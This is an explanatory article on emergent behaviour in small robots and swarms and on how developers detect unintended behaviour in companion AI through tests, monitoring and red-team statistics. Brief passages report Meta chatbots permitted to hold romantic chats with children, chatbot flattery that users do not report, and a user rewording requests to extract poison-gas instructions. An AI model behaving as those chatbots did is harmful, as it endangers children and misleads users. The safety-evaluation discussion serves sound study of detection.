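# Emergent behaviour in small robots and companion AI: how it arises and how developers detect it

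## What emergent behaviour means and what detecting it involves

In robotics and artificial intelligence, emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises from the interaction of a system's parts, training and surroundings, and that no rule or instruction in the system describes. Researchers have long studied it in small robots, whose simple rules make it easy to compare what the designer wrote with what the robot did. It now also matters in companion AI, which includes the chatbots, toys and robots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant.

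In a 2004 example, *About Nature of Emergent Behavior in Micro-Systems*, Kornienko, Kornienko and Levi simulated two kinds of tiny robot assembling a workpiece. One kind could only rotate objects and the other could only carry them, so neither could finish alone, yet nobody wrote a schedule for their cooperation. Each robot looked for nearby objects, read a mark recording how far work on an object had progressed, and acted if the assembly plan allowed it. Cooperation followed from these local rules. Its course depended on the step at which the robots happened to start, and the average assembly time ranged from roughly 2,600 to 3,600 time steps.

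The designers hoped for that cooperation, so "emergent" does not mean "unwanted". Unintended behaviour, which designers did not want or plan for, may be emergent or may be a plain fault. In August 2025, some people who wrote in English to Anthropic's chatbot Claude found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of its answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), engineers traced the characters to a server misconfiguration of 25 August and reversed it on 2 September. Engineers can locate a fault of this sort and end the behaviour by repairing the broken component, whereas emergent behaviour can appear while every component works as specified.

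Misuse is also distinct from emergent behaviour, because the user intends the bad result, for instance by rewording a request until a chatbot explains how to make a poisonous gas. Some behaviour that shocks the public is behaviour the maker allowed but did not advertise. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters report of August 2025, described an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. A Meta spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and Meta removed them.

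People who study language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, often use "emergence" in another sense. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, trace this use to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In one much-cited case, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got 8% of three-digit additions right and a model with 175 billion got 80%. They object that complexity scientists use the word more strictly, for a system that has reorganised so that a new and shorter description of it still predicts what it will do. A sudden gain in arithmetic has little to do with the problem in a talking toy, where the question is whether anybody programmed the behaviour.

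### The emergence test

In 1999 researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software and machines, were applying the word "emergent" to almost anything unexpected. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three clauses:

- **Design.** A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
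- **Observation.** An observer who knows that design in full describes what the running system does as a whole, in a different language L2.
- **Surprise.** The causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

Langton's ant is an example of emergent behaviour. It is a program that moves a marker, the "ant", around a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell, the ant paints the cell black and turns right. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, it creates a "highway", a repeating strip that continues indefinitely. Knowing both rules does not make the highway easier to foresee.

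The test's reliance on surprise is also a weakness, as its inventors' own examples show. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules (keep your distance, match your neighbours' heading, stay near them) will part around an obstacle and regroup. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987. Ronald and colleagues concede that it may no longer pass, because computer animators have used the technique so widely that it no longer surprises people, although the rules have not changed. They also disagreed with the roboticist Luc Steels about a robot that had one behaviour for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, and ended up driving along walls. Steels called the wall-following emergent because no part of the robot sensed or used the idea of an equal distance to the wall. Ronald and colleagues answered that anyone who knew the two behaviours could deduce the result. Steels's criterion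 is more useful for sorting cases, because a second person can check it against the robot's program without judging whether the result is surprising.

Even that check requires access to the program. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) imagine six objects moving evenly around a circle. The objects could be fixed to a rigid turntable, they could be separate bodies carried along by an outside force, or they could be robots that turn one way when a yes-or-no sensor detects another robot and the other way when it doesn't. The paths are identical in all three cases, but only the robots organise themselves. Two observers can therefore disagree about whether anything has emerged, and more footage will not settle it. Studying a chatbot's conversations has the same limit, since it took an internal document to reveal that Meta's staff had approved the romantic ones.

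*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) offers a criterion for emergence that does not depend on an observer's surprise. A large-scale feature of a system is emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that the states of the individual parts do not. This can be measured, so a claim of emergence can be shown to be false. The method still relies on an observer to choose which feature to measure.

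Surprise that does not wear off is a useful warning for an engineer. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) contrast two imaginary machines. One is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor, so the engineer who paints them can predict where it will go. The other is a cleaning robot whose controller comes from simulated evolution, in which a program varies many candidates and keeps the best. The robot picks up 72% of the litter, but its engineer cannot fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper argue that people trust the cart because it rests on a theory with known limits. No such theory covers the cleaning robot, so very rigorous testing is the only acceptable ground for confidence in it.

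### Three kinds of system

The behaviour of small robots and AI companions comes mainly from hand-built controllers, learned policies and language models. A hand-built controller is a circuit or program, designed by a person, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement. Its rules can be inspected, and unexpected behaviour tends to come from the robot's surroundings, as when a light-seeking robot of 1949 danced in front of a mirror. A learned policy is a controller produced by training. Designers choose a reward, a number that represents what they want, and a training program adjusts the policy over many trials to increase it, sometimes in ways the designers didn't anticipate. A language model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and further training makes it follow instructions. The maker of a companion then adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the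 model receives before the user speaks and that often include the character it should play.

The distance between L1 and L2 is greater in trained systems. An engineer can read a mail cart's track plan, but in a neural network, the kind of program behind language models and many learned policies, L1 consists of numerical connection strengths. Ronald and Sipper noted that someone who knows them all still cannot predict the output without running the computation. A companion's system prompt doesn't make it as easy to understand as the cart, even though the prompt is in plain English. A line such as "be a cheerful friend" is already in L2, because it names the behaviour the maker wants and leaves the mechanism to the training.

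### Where a developer can notice something

A developer can catch unintended behaviour in three ways: through tests before release, through monitoring during operation, and through users' reports. Monitoring means that a device, program or person watches the running system and raises an alarm. Anthropic used all three when Claude developed faults in 2025, and users' reports helped the most. Before a release, the company ran standard sets of test questions, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tried changes on small groups first. These checks missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovered from an isolated mistake. During operation, the company relied on noisy measurements, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints at first looked like ordinary feedback. They did not become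 frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation until late August. The investigation found three separate bugs, one of which had affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at the start and 16% in its worst hour.

Those faults had visible symptoms, but harm in a companion conversation can be much harder to see. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk may be subtle, spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary talk, so a monitor that reads one message at a time can miss them. Users' reports can also miss this harm, since a person who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain about it.

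### What an alarm is worth

Three quantities determine how far anyone can trust a monitor. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases it flags, specificity is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
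|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Of the monitor's 1,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 8%, and 999 are false. If it caught all 100 harmful conversations, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after the alarm. It is a great help to human reviewers, since 1,089 conversations picked at random would include only about one that was harmful. If the alarm ends the conversation automatically, the product cuts off 999 people who did nothing unusual. The number of alarms also overstates the size of the problem, here about elevenfold.

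Real base rates can be even lower. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and cautioned that such rare conversations are difficult to detect and measure. At a base rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred alarms from the monitor in the table would be correct.

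### What a clean test is worth

Rare failures cause a different problem before release, because a developer may run a set of tests without seeing any. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand showed how to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after such a result, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated the method for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, which is very close to 3/n when n is above about 30. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%, but cannot rule out a rate just below that.

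*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean tests, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A model that fails once in a thousand times would still pass all 520 prompts in a well-known test set 59% of the time. Passing all 520 is strong evidence against failures as common as one in a hundred, so Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless.

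The rule applies only if the tests are independent. Test writers often reword one idea into a family of prompts, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the rate the tests cannot rule out rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur also counts a series of probes as one trial if the tester adapts each probe to the last answer, so a hundred messages in one long companion chat would count as a single test.

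The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two public sets of test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Finding no failures on unrepresentative prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. Unrepresentative tests can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, also from October 2025, reports tests built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

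Tests can also miss failures because they are rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will almost certainly not appear in a thousand tests, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion answers. The researchers estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test query, even when all the answers sampled so far have been harmless, and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. Using 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. The method still requires test queries drawn from the same population as the real ones.

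## A light-seeking robot that danced at a mirror

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots at his home in the late 1940s and showed them to the press in December 1949. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. He wanted to test the idea that the brain's abilities might depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly they connect. A model with ten billion units was impractical, so he used two. He reckoned that two cells could produce seven modes of behaviour, depending on which was active and which was driving the other.

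Walter's published accounts gave few technical details, so for decades it was hard to tell how each behaviour arose. Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) supplied many of the missing details, using operating notes that Walter typed around 1960 and photographs from the institute's archive.

### The circuit and its four patterns

Each tortoise had two free wheels at the back and one at the front, which was turned by a driving motor. A steering motor rotated the front column, including the wheel, continuously in one direction. A photocell, or light sensor, sat on top of the column behind a shroud that admitted light only from the direction the wheel was heading. The shell hung on a rubber mount, and a knock or a steep slope shifted it enough to close a touch contact underneath.

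Two valves (vacuum tubes that amplify a signal) and two relays (switches worked by an electromagnet) connected these parts. The photocell's signal went through valve 1 and then valve 2, and each valve controlled the relay with the same number. A relay sent current to the driving motor when it was on and to the steering motor when it was off. Relay 1 supplied its current through a small lamp, which cut the motor's speed to about half. Relay 2 supplied full power. The robot's behaviour depended on which relays were on:

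| Pattern | Trigger | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving | Steering | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Darkness | on | off | half speed | full speed | lit |
| Approach | Moderate light | on | on | full speed | stopped | out |
| Avoidance of bright light | Bright light | off | on | full speed | half speed | lit |
| Obstacle avoidance | Shell displaced | alternating | alternating | alternating | alternating | lit |

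In the dark, the robot crept forward while its front wheel kept turning, so it travelled in a chain of loops and its photocell swept the whole room. It could do this indefinitely.

A moderate light produced a signal too weak to move relay 1, but once both valves had amplified it, it switched relay 2 on. The steering stopped at its current angle, and the robot set off at full speed. Unless the wheel was pointing straight ahead, the robot curved away from the light until the photocell lost it. Relay 2 then switched off and the column turned again, sometimes through nearly a full circle, until the photocell found the light. Each repetition left the robot better aimed. Because the link between the valves responded most strongly to changes, a faint, distant light switched relay 2 on only for a moment. The runs lengthened as the robot came closer.

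A lamp's brightness falls with the square of the distance, so it is four times as bright from two feet away as from four. Close to a 40-watt bulb, the signal was strong enough to switch relay 1 off after a single stage of amplification. The steering motor then restarted at half speed while the driving motor stayed at full power, and the robot swerved away.

The robot used the same two valves to avoid obstacles. When something pushed the shell aside, the touch contact connected the output of valve 2 back to the input of valve 1. This turned the amplifier into an oscillator, and the relays switched back and forth about once a second between their settings for darkness and for bright light. Walter (1953) explained in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* that the robot spent about a third of each cycle steering hard and pushing gently, and the rest pushing hard and steering gently. The driving wheel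 never ran backwards, but the column could turn it to face any direction, so the robot could pull away from whatever it had hit. The circuit could not amplify while it oscillated, so the robot did not respond to light until the shell had swung free and one more oscillation had passed.

### The mirror loop

Walter fitted the lamp to show the builders when the steering motor was running, which they could not otherwise easily see. They soon found that it also gave the robot a new behaviour.

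Suppose Elsie is exploring a dark room with the lamp lit, and the photocell turns towards a mirror. The lamp's reflection reaches the photocell and switches relay 2 on. The steering stops, the robot starts forward, and the lamp goes out, because relay 2 now feeds the driving motor directly and the current bypasses the bulb. The reflection disappears, so relay 2 switches off. The steering restarts and the lamp lights again. If the photocell still faces the mirror, the cycle repeats. In his 1953 book *The Living Brain*, Walter described the robot lingering there, "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus".

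The dance meets the criterion for emergence that Luc Steels applied to wall-following, since nothing in the circuit senses or represents a mirror. It also meets the surprise clause of the emergence test. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a web page on the history of the robots, quotes a 1954 talk in which Walter said that the behaviour had surprised the builders, although they ought to have been able to predict it. The circuit diagram shows a lamp and a light sensor with no wire between them, and every component works as intended. The mirror links the two by reflecting the lamp's light onto the sensor. Walter was right that the builders could have predicted the dance, but they would have had to ask whether the lamp's light could ever reach the sensor, which depends on the room as well as the robot.

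At a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in the 1950s, one of Walter's robot tortoises kept approaching women's legs. Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, attributes this to light reflecting off nylon stockings.

### Two tortoises and a tidy floor

The tortoises could not tell each other from a table lamp. When two met face to face, each could respond to the other's lamp as it did to its own lamp in a mirror. When Elmer's photocell detected Elsie's lamp, Elmer moved towards it and Elmer's own lamp went out, which removed the light that had been attracting Elsie. Both robots went through the same changes, and Walter wrote that the resulting oscillation ended in "a stately retreat".

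For the "tidying", Walter's notes describe a floor scattered with low, lightweight objects and, visible beyond them, a lamp that attracted the robot. The robot headed for the lamp, bumped into an object, butted it aside and went on. Near the lamp it veered off, wandered, and came back through the objects. Over time it cleared a space and sometimes left the objects in a neat arrangement against the wall. The result depended on obstacle avoidance overriding the response to light, and did not require a lamp on the robot. While its shell was touching something, the robot could not follow the lamp, but its pushing opened a path to it. Later, groups of robots following similarly simple rules pushed objects into heaps.

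Walter's notes are the main evidence for the tidying, and none of the photographs Holland reproduces shows it. The photographs show the mirror behaviour and the meeting of two tortoises, but they are less conclusive than they look.

### The candle in the photograph

In late 1949 or early 1950, someone fixed candles to the tortoises' shells, let the robots run in a dark room at Walter's house, and left a camera shutter open. Each flame left a bright line in the photograph along its robot's path. The University of the West of England keeps an online archive of the pictures and calls them the best scientific records of the tortoises' behaviour. One shows Elsie moving along a mirror in a regular zigzag. Walter used it in his 1954 talk as an example of the mirror behaviour, and said the zigzag appeared always and only when a robot was responding to its own reflection.

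Holland doubts that the picture shows the dance at all. The brightest lights in it by far are the candle and its reflection. Unlike the lamp, the candle stays lit when relay 2 switches on, so it cannot take part in the on-and-off loop. The photograph also shows a steady alternation of approach and withdrawal, whereas a drawing published with Walter's 1950 article in *Scientific American* shows an irregular, complicated path. Holland thinks Elsie was probably approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the mirror, backing off and approaching again.

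There is good evidence that a candle could have this effect. A typescript from the institute's archive describes another run, in which Elsie detected its own candle reflected in a polished fire-screen and spent some time "chasing its tail". The builders seem to have known that stray candlelight was a problem, since one photograph shows what looks like a metal screen between the flame and the photocell. Such a screen would block light travelling straight from the candle to the photocell, but not light reflected from a mirror in front. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* adds that the loops in the trace are flattened on one side, with bright spots where the flat stretches begin, as one would expect if the robot had stopped against the glass.

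The same objection applies to the picture of Elmer and Elsie together. The typescript describes a courtly dance driven by the two headlamps, then a scramble for the lit hutch where the robots were meant to recharge. But both robots were carrying candles, so Holland concludes that these probably caused at least part of the interaction.

Later accounts of the mirror dance disagree about its mechanism. In Boden's version, the robot touched the mirror, moved away, and was then drawn back by the lamp. In IEEE Spectrum's, it retreated when the reflection became too bright. Walter's own explanation involves neither contact nor excessive brightness. The lamp also could not have drawn the robot all the way to the glass, as Boden's version requires, because it went out as soon as the robot began to approach. A candle could have, so her description fits Holland's reading of the photograph better than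 it fits Walter's circuit.

The dance may still have happened. The 1950 drawing shows Elmer and the photograph shows Elsie, and the two robots had different motors and shells. The circuit also makes some flickering likely whenever a reflection was strong enough to switch relay 2 on. But Walter's stronger claim, that the robot moved in a distinctive way seen nowhere else, lacks independent support and rests on his descriptions and one drawing.

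Walter was also a showman, so his own account is not enough. Holland examined a 1950 BBC newsreel and found that obstacle avoidance was not working on one of the tortoises, that part of the film ran at double speed, and that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for Elsie's straight run into her hutch. Newspapers are even less reliable. *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities* (Otago Daily Times, February 1948) credited one of Walter's tortoises with microphones, a dislike of damp weather and a habit of purring at visitors in silk stockings.

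### Attempts to repeat the dance

Elmer and Elsie disappeared after 1951 and were probably scrapped. That year Walter's technician, Bunny Warren, built six tortoises that were more reliable, and one of them turned up in Bristol in 1995. It still worked but was too fragile for long experiments, so Holland's team copied it. According to UWE's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, the two replicas, Ninja and Amy, accurately reproduce the behaviour of the originals. That statement is general and does not mention a trial with a mirror.

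*Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* gives a less favourable report. Its writer visited the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2009 to see the replicas and heard there that the staff had been unable to reproduce the self-recognition behaviour satisfactorily. This is hearsay, and the writer does not name the speaker or say how many trials there were, how dark the room was, or what would have counted as satisfactory.

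Even a well-documented failure of the replicas to dance would be hard to interpret. The replicas copy the 1951 design and have modern motors. The dance depends on how quickly the relays switch, how fast the bulb fades, and how far the column turns before the lamp lights again. Small differences in any of these could leave the photocell pointing past the mirror when the light returns.

Walter also described how a run-down battery would weaken the amplifier until bright light no longer repelled the robot, which would then enter its lit hutch and recharge. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a technical guide to the circuit, reports that neither the restored tortoise nor the replicas have done this, and suggests that the relay contacts may need finer adjustment. Holland found no record that the originals ever completed the cycle either. The replicas' failure could therefore mean that Walter exaggerated,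 or that nobody has yet found the right settings.

### Whether the dance would count as self-recognition

Walter argued in 1950 that if an animal behaved like this in front of a mirror, a biologist would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. Three years later he added that the tortoise outdid many "high" animals, which treat their reflection as another animal. He reasoned that because the behaviour occurred only in front of a mirror, it could serve as a sign that the robot was responding to itself.

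The circuit gives a simpler explanation. If a person held a torch in front of Elsie and switched it off whenever the robot's lamp went out, then on again when it lit, the photocell would receive the same sequence of light and dark as it does from a mirror, and the robot would jig in the same way. The dance is therefore a response to any light that goes out when the robot starts towards it, including its own reflection. The robot has no memory in which to register that the light depends on its own actions.

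Psychologists now require more than a distinctive reaction to a mirror as evidence of self-recognition. In the mark test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body where only a mirror can reveal it, and watches whether the animal tries to inspect or remove it. According to *Mirror-mediated string-pulling task in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, chimpanzees that passed had first treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, then begun to use the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. A robot tortoise could not take this test, because its photocell registers only how much light arrives. *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons* criticises the mark test because it forces a yes-or-no answer and because many individuals fail it even in species that are supposed to pass. A looser test would help the tortoise only if it accepted any unusual movement near a mirror.

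Walter's claim does show a weakness in judging by behaviour alone. If a unique reaction to a mirror were enough, a circuit with two valves and a bulb would qualify. The typescript from his institute also contains a better idea, that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's effect on the surroundings. Roboticists have since built machines that do something similar. *Building a robotic self* describes a robot that learns to predict what it will see when it issues a movement command. It compares the prediction with the image in the mirror, and a small error is evidence that it caused the movement. Elsie's circuit changed the light in front of her but did not compare it with a prediction.

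### Instruments that alter behaviour

The builders noticed the mirror behaviour by watching the robot, helped by an indicator lamp that flickered as relay 2 switched on and off. The lamp also caused the behaviour, because it emitted light, the only thing the robot's photocell could detect. The device for observing the robot had become one of its stimuli. A meter with a needle would have shown the state of the steering motor without affecting the photocell. Anyone adding a monitor to a robot can check for this problem by listing what the monitor emits and what the robot senses, then looking for anything on both lists.

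The lamp was a permanent part of the tortoise, so whatever it caused would also happen in an ordinary living room with a mirror, but the candle was there only for the photograph. If Holland is right, the candle caused the zigzag, and a tortoise running without one would never have moved that way. A developer who mistook the zigzag for normal behaviour would be trying to explain or fix something that happened only during the recording.

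Even without this interference, a path on film is weak evidence of what the circuit was doing. Several photographs show Elsie circling a light, which Walter took as proof that the robot avoided excessive brightness. Holland points out that repeated approaches with imperfect aim could produce the same circle, and that candles were probably too dim to trigger the avoidance pattern. In some pictures, the indicator lamp also left a faint trace beside the candle's, and its loops show when the robot was exploring.

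Two further runs at the mirror could have separated the lamp's effect from the candle's. In the first, Elsie would carry the candle with her lamp covered. If she still zigzagged, the lamp was not responsible. The lamp would have to be covered rather than unscrewed, because relay 1 fed its motor through the bulb, so removing the bulb would also have changed her speed. In the second, she would run with the lamp uncovered and no candle, while the camera recorded the lamp's own faint trail.

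## Robot groups that built heaps and stalled on one faulty motor

Testing one robot at a time may not show what a group of them will do. In 1996, Maris and te Boekhorst published an experiment in which several small robots gathered scattered cubes into heaps. The robots' only rule was to turn away from any obstacle they detected. Grey Walter's tortoise had also tidied a floor without a rule for tidying, but it was heading for a lamp, while these robots had no target.

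### Heaps from a blind spot

The heaps depended on where the robots' sensors were. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute*, describe robots with two infrared sensors and cubes no wider than the gap between them. Song, Kim and Shell, in *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots*, give the number of sensors as six. In both accounts, a robot could detect a cube to one side of its path but not one directly in front.

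A robot turned away from a cube slightly to its left or right. If a cube was directly ahead, the robot's sensors didn't detect it, so the robot kept driving and pushed the cube along until a sensor detected something else, such as a second cube. The robot then turned away, as its rule required, and left the first cube beside the second.

Two cubes together are easier to detect than one, so the pair was more likely to stop the next robot that arrived pushing a cube. A robot approaching a large heap usually detected part of it off to one side and turned away without taking anything, though occasionally one met a cube at the edge head-on and pushed it out. Small heaps lose cubes more easily because each cube has fewer others around it to make a robot turn away. Heaps therefore merge as robots move cubes one at a time from small heaps to large ones.

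Song and colleagues tested a theory of this process with five robots and 20 square boxes. For each heap size, they divided the number of boxes removed by the number deposited. According to the theory, a single heap will eventually remain if this ratio falls steadily as heaps get larger. Their robots drove straight ahead and turned at random when something pressed the bumper. One box was too light to press the bumper but two were heavy enough, so a robot pushed a box until it reached another, much as in the 1996 experiment.

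With this rule alone, most of the heaps formed against the walls in all three 90-minute trials. A wall stops a robot just as a very large heap does, and a box lying flat against it is hard to dislodge. Song and colleagues solved the problem without giving the robots a way to recognise walls. Some robots followed the edge of the arena and struck boxes at an angle to pry them loose. Others did the same for a few seconds at a time and then crossed the middle. A group of two crossing robots and three edge-followers produced one large central heap in every trial. A group of five edge-followers did not meet the theory's condition, because they loosened boxes but seldom moved them inwards.

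Maris and te Boekhorst varied the numbers of robots and cubes. A robot working alone never made a single large heap, and Gauci and colleagues say it produced no clustering at all. Groups of more than four worked more slowly. The avoidance rule may explain both results. A lone robot abandons a cube only at another cube or at a wall, and cubes at the wall are hard to recover. With other robots around, an encounter can also interrupt a push and leave a cube in the open, where a heap can start. In larger groups, robots meet so often that they drop cubes before reaching a heap and spend much of their time avoiding each other.

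Gauci and colleagues used simulated evolution to find a controller for robots with one forward-facing sensor and no memory. In simulation, even one robot with this controller could cluster objects on its own. In ten trials with five real robots and 20 objects, an average of 86.5% of the objects were in one cluster after ten minutes.

The 1996 heaps were emergent by Luc Steels's criterion, since nothing in the robots sensed or represented a heap, but they were also welcome. The paper's title, *Exploiting physical constraints: Heap formation through behavioral error in a group of robots*, presents the blind spot as an error worth using. Maris and te Boekhorst also classed cubes pushed against the wall as "lost", which makes sense only if they were hoping for heaps elsewhere. In another product the same blind spot could be a defect, and adding one forward-facing sensor would remove both it and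 the heaps.

Engineers now produce such behaviour deliberately. Nanowerk's *Simple robots that collectively build and excavate are inspired by ants* (2026) describes Harvard robots that follow patterns of light and add to them as they move. Researchers can switch the group between building and dismantling by changing how strongly the robots follow the light and whether they deposit or remove material.

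### How one motor can hold back a swarm

Researchers often assumed that a swarm, a large group of simple robots without a leader, would tolerate failures because other members could take over. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined that assumption for robots that stay together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts its presence. If it loses contact with a neighbour, and too few of its other neighbours can still hear that robot, it turns back. Robots that detect a beacon turn back more readily when they lose contact, and this difference draws the whole group towards the beacon until the robots surround it.

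Winfield and Nembrini listed six ways a robot could fail and traced the effect of each on five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but might still communicate. Three came from motor failure and three from a worst-case control fault that left the robot standing still or turning on the spot.

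A total power failure was the least harmful of the six failures. The other robots lose radio contact with the dead robot and treat it as an obstacle. If only a robot's motors fail, it keeps broadcasting, and its neighbours keep trying to stay with it. Winfield and Nembrini called this "anchoring" the swarm. The broken motor is an ordinary fault, but the group's stalling is emergent because every healthy robot is following its rules correctly and has no rule to wait for a broken one.

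Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled research robots. The robots stayed together using infrared light instead of radio. Each robot moved away from close neighbours, and after 2.5 seconds without needing to do so, it turned towards its estimate of the group's centre. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly more distance from others than robots in shadow did. This difference moved the group towards the beacon, provided it had at least five robots, although no single robot could tell which direction the beacon was in.

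The researchers disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind. There were ten runs for each condition:

| Failure | Average time to escape |
|---|---|
| None (time needed to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s |

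One dead robot added about a minute, which is small compared with the variation between runs. One robot with dead motors but working signals added about nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the faulty ones.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated how a swarm's reliability would change with its size. If a robot runs for an average of M hours before failing, the chance that it still works after t hours is p = e^(−t/M). The chance that at least k of N robots still work is the sum of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) over i from k to N, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They set M to eight hours, based on a study that tracked 13 robots over two years. If a swarm of ten needed only five working robots, its reliability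 would start to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes.

This calculation, which makes spare robots look valuable, ignores anchoring. A swarm of N robots moves at a speed proportional to 1/√N and has a diameter proportional to √N. To escape a failed robot, it must travel half its diameter on average. Dividing that distance by the speed gives an escape time proportional to N. Ten robots took a measured 879 seconds to escape, or 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm.

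The trials also suggested that a swarm could recover if no more than a tenth of its robots had failed. A swarm of 20 could therefore tolerate two failures, and the model predicts an average of 1.2 further failures during the roughly 29 minutes it would need to escape. A swarm of 40 could tolerate four, but it would need about 59 minutes, and the model predicts 4.6 failures in that time. The estimated reliability is about 0.9 for the swarm of 20 and 0.5 for the swarm of 40. If M were tripled to 24 hours, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9.

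These figures are rough because Bjerknes and Winfield tested only ten robots and assumed that larger swarms would stay circular and tolerate the same proportion of failures. They also treated every failure as a motor failure with the signals still working. This is a worst case, since many real failures, such as a flat battery, would do much less harm. The conclusion that reliability eventually falls with size is more secure, because it depends only on larger swarms suffering more failures and taking longer to escape each one.

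Later work has found anchoring in other designs. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) simulated locust-like robots that follow each other by sight and found that a few stalled robots could disrupt the whole group. A moving robot struggles to tell its neighbours' motion from its own, so the team made the robots pause briefly to watch. A stalled neighbour is then easy to spot, but a healthy robot that has paused can look stalled too. The pauses must therefore be short, and the robots must allow for some mistakes when avoiding neighbours that seem faulty.

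### Comparing a robot with its neighbours

The simplest way to detect a failed robot is to have every robot send a regular signal and to treat silence as a failure. This finds robots that have lost power, which do little harm, but it can miss a robot that is still transmitting after its motors have died, which can hold the group in place. Detecting that robot requires checking what it is doing.

In *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological*, Tarapore, Lima and colleagues based a detector for abnormal robot behaviour on the immune system, which learns to tolerate the body's own tissues even as they change. In the model they used, the immune system tolerates molecules that are abundant and persistent and attacks those that are neither. Their detector similarly accepts what most robots are doing and flags what few are doing, so nobody has to specify normal behaviour in advance.

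Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, adapted the method to the limited sensors of e-pucks and tested it on 20 simulated robots. Each robot answers six yes-or-no questions about every neighbour in range:

- Has it had another robot within 15 cm for most of the past ten seconds?
- Has it had one between 15 and 30 cm away for most of that time?
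- Has it travelled more than 15% of the distance it could have covered?
- Does it change direction while moving more than 5% of the time?
- Does it do so that often with other robots nearby?
- Does it do so that often with none nearby?

The six answers form a pattern. Robots share their observations to correct errors, and each then runs a small simulation of two kinds of immune cell, one that attacks and one that restrains the attack. The robot classes a common pattern as normal because it favours the restraining cells, and a rare pattern as abnormal because it leaves the attacking cells in the majority. The robots collect these results for nine seconds and then vote. The swarm reaches a decision about a pattern once a robot has received more than five votes about it.

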